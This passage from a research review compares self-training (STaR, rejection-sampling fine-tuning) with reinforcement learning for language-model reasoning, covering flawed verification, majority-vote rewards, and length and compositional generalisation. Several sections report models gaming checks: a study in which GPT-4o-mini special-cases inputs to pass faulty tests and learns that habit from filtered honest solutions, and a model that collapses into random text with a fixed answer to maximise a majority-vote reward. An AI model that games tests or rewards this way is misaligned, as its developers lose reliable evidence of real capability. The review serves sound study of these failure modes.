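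Filtering still helps in this example because it raises the share of attempts with sound reasoning from 20% to 56%, and GRPO tends to do the same. When every attempt at a question is a guess, neither method can improve the reasoning. They can only make that question's right option more likely, which is memorisation. GRPO even gives lucky guesses extra weight when they are rare.

Balancing easy and hard questions can increase the share of lucky guesses in the training set. Suppose a model reliably solves 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the other 60%. With one attempt per question, 23% of the accepted answers are lucky guesses. With ten attempts, the model guesses correctly at least once on 89% of the questions it can't reliably solve. If the developer then keeps one correct answer per question, 57% of the training set is lucky guesses. Keeping all the correct answers would leave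 the share at 23%, but most of the answers would come from the easy questions. The larger share of lucky guesses could explain why Koh and colleagues found more bad reasoning when they favoured hard problems.

### Temperature and hints

Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures as another way to get answers to problems the model had failed. Temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than STaR without hints. The researchers report that higher temperatures made right answers with wrong reasoning much more likely, and that training on such reasoning prevented generalisation. On addition problems, where the model writes out each step, the working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

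Later methods do not seem to have the same problem. Yuan et al. and Singh et al. both sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and still improved accuracy on new problems. Their models were stronger than GPT-J, so a larger share of their correct answers probably had sound reasoning. Yuan et al. also removed solutions with faulty calculations. A temperature that is too high for one model may therefore suit another.

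STaR's hints have a similar drawback. A model that sees the right answer can work backwards to a plausible justification, or restate the answer after unrelated steps. In preliminary experiments for ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues found that hints led to substantially more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, so they didn't use hints. Koh and colleagues switched hints off for mathematics because the hints clearly lowered accuracy.

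Zelikman and colleagues had better results with hints, though mostly outside word problems. On CommonsenseQA, hints let the model train on an extra 8.5% of the questions, and accuracy was 3.7 points higher than without them. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the problems to the training set and made little difference. Hints also helped the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. The model worked through these sums using a fixed procedure in which a wrong step nearly always led to a wrong total, so the verifier could catch most bad reasoning.

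Checking the reasoning itself is the more direct remedy. With the stricter filter that Zhang tested on GSM8K, accuracy rose for five rounds, and Setlur and colleagues improved results by locating harmful steps. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning when a question has only two possible answers.

### Traits the verifier does not check

A solution can be correct and soundly reasoned and still contain something the developer does not want the model to learn. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed this with programming problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing code that returned the wrong test's expected output for that input instead of solving the problem.

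Researchers sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant treating some inputs as special cases. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. They took ten samples per problem, used another language model to reject the ones that cheated, and checked the rest by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 honest solutions. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those prompts and solutions.

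On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more than before fine-tuning, although it had trained only on honest solutions. A second copy, trained with the prompts unchanged, cheated less than before. The difference therefore came from training on the solutions under a different prompt from the one used to write them.

Azarbal and colleagues think the model learned the habit from the reasoning in the honest solutions. Half of the solutions mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. In one solution, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case for this test, then wrote the correct function.

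Training can increase a habit even when filtering has reduced it. Suppose that, with the instruction, the model plans to pass the tests at any cost in 50 of 100 answers, and cheats in 28 of those 50 and in none of the others. Removing the cheating leaves 72 answers, of which 22, or 31%, contain such a plan. If the model makes such plans only 10% of the time without the instruction, training on the filtered answers under the ordinary prompt roughly triples that rate. On new problems, no filter removes the answers in which the plan leads to cheating.

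Experiments on other models fit this explanation. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same 146 solutions increased its cheating. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less afterwards, but more than when the training prompts kept the instruction. GPT-4o-mini showed the strongest effect, perhaps because it had written the solutions. Training can pass on traits through patterns in a text that are unrelated to its meaning, and this seems to work best when the same model writes the text and learns from it. Fine-tuning on the code alone, without the reasoning, would help separate the two explanations. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it.

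The experiment does not show that ordinary RFT teaches cheating. RFT uses the same prompt for sampling and training, as was done for the copy of the model that cheated less. STaR is closer to the experiment because it also deletes part of the prompt, the hint, before training. Azarbal and colleagues are almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models cheat on tests today. They saw the effect only in the programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

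RL also normally uses the same prompt for sampling and training, so it avoids this particular problem. But it shares the wider problem that rewarding the final answer reinforces everything in the text that led to it, including intentions that the verifier never checks. If the verifier is a set of faulty tests, both methods will reinforce cheating directly.

### Majority votes in place of a verifier

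When no answer key exists, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as the right one, as Zelikman and colleagues suggested for STaR in 2022. The most common answer is often more reliable than a single attempt. After training by Singh and colleagues, PaLM 2-L scored 41.9% on MATH with one greedy answer and 48.8% with the most common of 64 answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used majority votes as the reward in RL (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every answer that matched the most common result earned a reward of 1. They trained the model on three sets of mathematics problems and compared the method with RL that used the true answers. They measured average accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data.

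At first, the majority-vote method improved at almost the same rate as RL with true answers. When trained on problems from MATH or from past AIME competitions, it matched the best result of RL with true answers. When trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the accuracy that RL with true answers finally reached. With all three training sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's.

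Accuracy then collapsed on DAPO, while RL with true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose and the model moved sharply away from the base model. It had learned to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximises a majority-vote reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued beyond two passes.

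Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. This preserves the gains but still requires a small answer key.

Fine-tuning on majority answers has the same weakness, because it also rewards agreement instead of correctness. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote and training makes it more common. Earlier work that fine-tuned on majority answers mostly used one or a few rounds, which limits both the gain and the damage. With a single round, the vote comes from a fixed model, so the model in training cannot raise its score by changing the majority answer. RL and repeated self-training both recompute the vote from the updated model, so both can reinforce the model's mistakes.

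## Do the gains carry over to harder problems and new combinations?

A model that has learned a general method should be able to apply it to longer problems than it trained on and combine it with other skills. This is harder than the test by Chu and colleagues, which changed the rule for card values but kept the problems the same size. Both filtered self-training and reinforcement learning (RL) have produced models that pass these harder tests and models that fail them completely. The outcome depends heavily on whether the starting model sometimes solves the training problems and whether those problems require the skill being tested.

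### Longer sums and larger mazes

STaR had already solved some sums that were longer than any in its training set. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, went much further with transformers of only 14 million parameters. One model first trained on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. It then went through the following loop about a hundred times:

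1. The researchers generate 50,000 new sums with numbers one digit longer than before.
2. The model answers them.
3. The model trains on its answers together with all the earlier data, with the newest answers making up half of what it sees.

In this task, the model writes numbers with the last digit first, so it can handle carries as it goes. It reached 100 digits without a filter. Harder tasks needed filtering, which the researchers did in two ways without an answer key. A length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because a model tends to drop digits or steps when a problem is too long for it. For majority voting, the researchers trained three or five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if all three, or at least four of the five, agreed on it.

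| Task | Correct answers supplied for | Range reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | Up to 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Addition, usual order | Up to 10 digits | 70 digits, over 98% correct | Length |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path in a maze of 30 points | Up to 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

This is the clearest success for self-training on harder problems, but by the end the model had trained on its own answers to sums of almost every length in the test. In each round, it only had to generalise to sums one digit longer. The number of extra digits it could handle in one jump did grow as the rounds went on. Lee and colleagues did not compare the method with RL, so the experiment does not show which would have generalised to longer sums.

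They also tried real verifiers on the mazes. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking only that the path ended in the right place, and majority voting worked about as well as checking both. Most verifiers for mathematics check only the final answer, so they may guard against faulty steps less well than the success of self-training on mazes suggests.

### How errors build up

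When the filter lets wrong answers through, training on them makes the model less accurate on the next length, which produces more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. If 1% of the answers are wrong in one round and the error rate grows by half each round, 58% are wrong after ten more rounds. If a filter removes about nine-tenths of the wrong answers each round, the errors no longer accumulate.

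Without a filter, accuracy on addition in the usual order collapsed after a few rounds, and accuracy on six-by-six-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Voting among separately trained models helped because they seldom make the same mistake. On five-by-six-digit multiplication, the five models averaged 31% accuracy, but when at least four of them agreed on an answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time.

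Lee and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the training data. The model tolerated wrong answers up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Dropped digits and off-by-one digits, the mistakes the model itself tends to make, did more damage than random numbers. The model also memorised its mistakes. Its accuracy on the problems it had mislabelled fell as training continued, but it could still improve on longer sums.

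Another way to get better labels is to build them from easier problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model that knows 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 joins the two answers to label 1133 + 2244 as 3377. Joining answers this way fails when a carry crosses from one block of digits to the next, so a filter removes those sums. The trained model still solved test sums with such carries.

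They also used the method to teach Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to write chains of commands for processing text. Training on its own direct answers to whole chains achieved little. Training on chains assembled from its answers to single steps worked much better, and the gains carried over to chains of five and six commands, although the training chains had at most four. However, the model was less accurate at combining commands it had practised only individually. Its average accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in a training chain, 73% when it had practised one of the commands only individually, and 46% when it had practised all of them only individually.

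### Composing string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, compared RFT with RL on new combinations of skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings of characters, with uninformative names such as func_16. They gave the model the definitions while it generated its first training answers but removed them before fine-tuning, so it had to learn what each name meant.

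The function func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. To work out func_15(func_16("aab")), the model must first turn "aab" into "ab" and then bracket each character, which gives "«a»«b»". In the opposite order, the brackets separate the two a's, so func_16 has nothing to remove and the answer is "«a»«a»«b»". A model that always computes each function correctly on its own can still fail on the combination if it applies them in the wrong order or stops after the first.

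In the second stage, the model practised on pairs of functions from one group, and the researchers tested it on combinations from the other. They used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, for RL and iterated RFT for self-training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Functions in each test problem | RL on single functions | Iterated RFT on pairs | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Under 25 | 15 | 64 |
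| Three | Near 0 | At most 2.6 | 27 |
| Four | Near 0 | Well below RL on pairs | About 15 |

The gains from RL on pairs of functions carried over to longer chains, although accuracy roughly halved with each added function. The gains from RL on single functions did not carry over, even though accuracy on single-function problems rose to about 90%. Both the algorithm and the training problems therefore mattered.

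The models also failed in different ways. On chains of three, the model trained with RFT ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, usually by working through only one function. The model trained with RL on pairs never did this, and most of its errors came from misapplying a single function.

Some of the skill also carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved 17% of problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35%. A model trained on pairs but never taught the basics of Countdown failed completely.

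These results are also evidence that RL can do more than make a model more reliable. On chains of five functions, the RL model's lead over its starting model grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues also found. However, the model had probably seen nested function calls in pretraining, so the experiment cannot show that RL taught it composition from nothing.

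### Why rejection-sampling fine-tuning did so poorly

The RFT model scored only 15% even on pairs, the chain length it had trained on, so it had not learned composition in a way that worked with other functions.

One possible reason is that some training pairs do not require composition. In random strings of six lower-case letters, no two neighbouring letters are the same 82% of the time, and func_16 then changes nothing. A model that doesn't apply func_16 to such a string still gets the right answer, and RFT trains it on that answer. Yuan, Chen and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

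Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something similar in a setting where a program could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems exceed that limit if the model applies one rule per step, so it has to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a".

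RFT improved faster than GRPO at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and gained its largest lead on the hardest problems. The two hardest groups were harder than anything in training. The starting model solved none of their 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but after GRPO it solved some of them within 16 attempts. Both methods produced shortcuts, but most of RFT's broke the rules, while GRPO increasingly produced valid merged steps and reused them on other problems.

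Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of wrong answers, which RFT discards. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct answers and five of the wrong ones. GRPO gives the shortcut a total weight of 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and makes it less likely. RFT trains on the correct answer that contains it. But the shortcut appears in only 50% of the correct answers, compared with 75% of all eight, so RFT with enough fresh samples should also make it rarer. The use of wrong answers therefore cannot be the full explanation.

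They repeated the RL part of the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, using 40 circuits at each of four levels of difficulty. With 16 attempts per circuit, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels. The starting model rarely solved these circuits even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned a simplification that none of the training problems had required. They did not test RFT here.

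### Where reinforcement learning did not extend composition

In two experiments from 2026, RL taught composition only when fine-tuning had introduced it first. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems chained several parts, with the answer to each part going into the next. Fine-tuning included two-part chains for one copy of the model and only single-part problems for another. Both copies were then trained with GRPO on chains of three to five parts. The first copy improved substantially on these chains, but the second did not improve at all, although it could solve the parts separately.

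Krishnamurthy and colleagues see this as conflicting with the string experiment, but the two experiments used different training problems. The string model practised on pairs, the shortest possible combination, whereas the arithmetic model that had never seen a chain had to start with three parts or more and may have succeeded too rarely to earn any reward.

In a related test, they varied how hard the RL problems were. They fine-tuned models on single problems of two to five steps and tested them on problems of six to nine steps. A model that had learned two strategies, working forwards from the start and backwards from the result, scored 47.0% before RL. It scored 60.0% after RL on problems of two to five steps, and 95.7% after RL on problems of six to nine. Much of the gain came from learning which strategy suited which problem. For models with only one strategy, RL on the shorter problems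 lowered accuracy on the longer ones, from 57.0% to 48.0% with forward reasoning and from 24.5% to 18.4% with backward reasoning. RL can also fail to improve results on longer problems, then, when its training problems are no harder than those the model has already practised.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, used a harder kind of composition. They gave Qwen3-8B three examples of a grid of coloured cells before and after a change, and it had to write the program that produced the change, choosing from 119 basic operations. The prompt in the string task names the functions and their order, but here the model has to find them among up to 14,000 ordered pairs, many of which do not fit together.

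A model fine-tuned only on single operations and then trained with GRPO solved at most 1% of two-operation tasks within 64 attempts. Ma and Anand also sampled 512 programs from the fine-tuned model for each of 500 such tasks, and none of the 256,000 was correct. This only tested sampling, but RFT would have had no correct two-operation answers to train on, and GRPO had almost no reward to learn from.

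Adding 100 two-operation examples to the fine-tuning data raised success within 64 attempts to 18.3%, but only if the examples needed two operations and the example grids in the prompt ruled out simpler programs. For example, mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. A model trained on such examples can learn to look for the single operation. The table gives success within 64 attempts, in per cent.

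| Two-operation examples in fine-tuning | Grids chosen to rule out simpler programs | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| No single operation does the same | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| A simpler program does the same | 0.6 | 0.1 |

GRPO added 2.1 points at 64 attempts when it started from a model trained on 100 good examples, but the gain disappeared at 512 attempts. It did not improve performance on programs of three or four operations from any starting point. Training on more examples worked better, and 250 examples raised success on two-operation tasks to 33.6%. In this experiment, most of the ability to combine operations came from supervised examples, and RL mainly made existing solutions more reliable.

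### Training on separate skills

Mathematical problems show a similar pattern. *OMEGA* used RL to train models on two skills separately, without any problem that needed both. Accuracy on each skill often exceeded 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem required both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but gains from RL on separate skills do not reliably carry over to combined tasks.

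Adding combined problems to the training set can help considerably. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a quantity in the second. A model with four billion parameters solved 40.3% of chains of three problems after RL on the original problems alone, and 69.4% after RL that included the pairs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 58.5% without the pairs and 78.4% with them. Two models of intermediate size gained 27 and 10 percentage points.

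Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that the form of a combination also matters. On Countdown, the gains from RL carried over to problems with more numbers than in training and to arrangements of operations that the model had not practised. The models learned balanced expressions first, such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), where each half is a small problem. They had more trouble when most of the operations were on the right side, as in 5 − (4 − (3 − 2)). One possible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the 5 before it has worked out what to subtract. Average accuracy on Countdown can hide this weakness if balanced expressions are common in the test.

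### Which conditions predict transfer

The table compares the set-ups. "Gain" refers to performance on the problems in the fourth column.

| Task and method | What the model knew at the start | Training problems | Test problems | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and mazes, self-training | Short problems | Slightly longer ones in each round | Much longer ones | Large, if errors stayed rare |
| String functions, RFT | Single functions | Pairs | Two or more functions, in new combinations | Small |
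| String functions, RL | Single functions | Pairs | Two or more functions, in new combinations | Large, falling with length |
| String functions, RL | Single functions | Single functions | Two or more functions | Little or none |
| Symbol arithmetic, RL | Single problems | Chains of three to five | Chains of three to five | None |
| Symbol arithmetic, RL | Single problems and two-part chains | Chains of three to five | Chains of three to five | Large |
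| Grid programs, RL | Single operations | One to five operations | Two operations | Almost none |
| Grid programs, RL | Single operations and some pairs | One to five operations | Two to four operations | Small for two, none beyond |
| Mathematical skills, RL | General pretraining | Two skills separately | Both skills together | Little |
| Countdown, RL | General pretraining | Fewer numbers | More numbers, new arrangements | Clear, but uneven |

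The best predictor of whether gains from self-training carry over to harder problems is the share of the model's answers that are correct at the next level of difficulty. Difficulty has to increase slowly enough between rounds to keep that share high, and a filter has to remove most of the wrong answers. It also helps if wrong methods rarely produce right answers, as with long sums.

For RL to work, the model must know the separate skills, and the training problems must require it to combine them. The model must solve some of those problems but not all. RL can start from a much lower success rate than self-training without an answer key, because a verifier identifies the few correct answers.

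A simple calculation shows why the length of the first training problems matters. Suppose a model applies a single function correctly 90% of the time but passes the result on to the next function only 10% of the time. It solves a pair of functions with probability 0.9² × 0.1, or 8.1%, so a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success 74% of the time. For a chain of five, the probability is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴, or about one in 17,000, and about one group in a thousand contains a success. If training on pairs then raises the chance of passing on a result to 90%, the model solves 39% of chains of five without having trained on any.

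Shin and colleagues taught a small transformer chains of one and two string operations, then trained it with GRPO on chains of five. The model never sampled a correct answer, so it learned nothing. They then briefly fine-tuned it on chains assembled from its own answers to single steps, only 77% of which were correct as assembled. After that, the model improved steadily with GRPO. The string functions came from the experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, which suggests that a lack of early successes explains at least some of the conflict between the studies.

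Early success does not fully explain the results. Although RFT and RL on pairs started from the same string model, RL did far better. Performance on grid programs also improved little with RL, even after the model had learned to solve some of them.

### A design that could reconcile the findings

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used string functions to vary which skills and combinations of skills appear in fine-tuning and in RL. A new experiment could use the same functions, add self-training and control the length of the problems, varying each condition separately.

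Researchers would train a small transformer from scratch on single functions, so that its pretraining data contained no nested calls. They would keep one copy as it is, fine-tune a second on pairs in which one function does not affect the result, and fine-tune a third on pairs in which both do. They would then train each copy once with GRPO and once with RFT that samples new answers at every step, using the same number of rollouts. The training problems would be pairs, chains of three to five functions, or chains that grow by one function whenever the model solves half of the current ones. This makes 18 combinations, and models of this size need little enough compute that each combination could be repeated several times.

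The tests would chain together two to eight functions that the model had never combined. In a second set, the model would see strings before and after a change and have to identify which functions produced the change, as in the grid task. The researchers would also record how often each copy solved its training problems before training began.

If early success is what matters, both methods should fail when the unprepared copy starts on long chains, and both should do well when the chains grow gradually. If RFT falls behind GRPO only on the copy that practised unnecessary functions, its weakness on string functions came mainly from shortcuts in the training data. If GRPO leads on the well-prepared copy with growing chains, that would be strong evidence that RL teaches composition better. If models learn to carry out long chains but cannot identify which functions produced a change, the string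 and grid results do not conflict, because they measure different skills.
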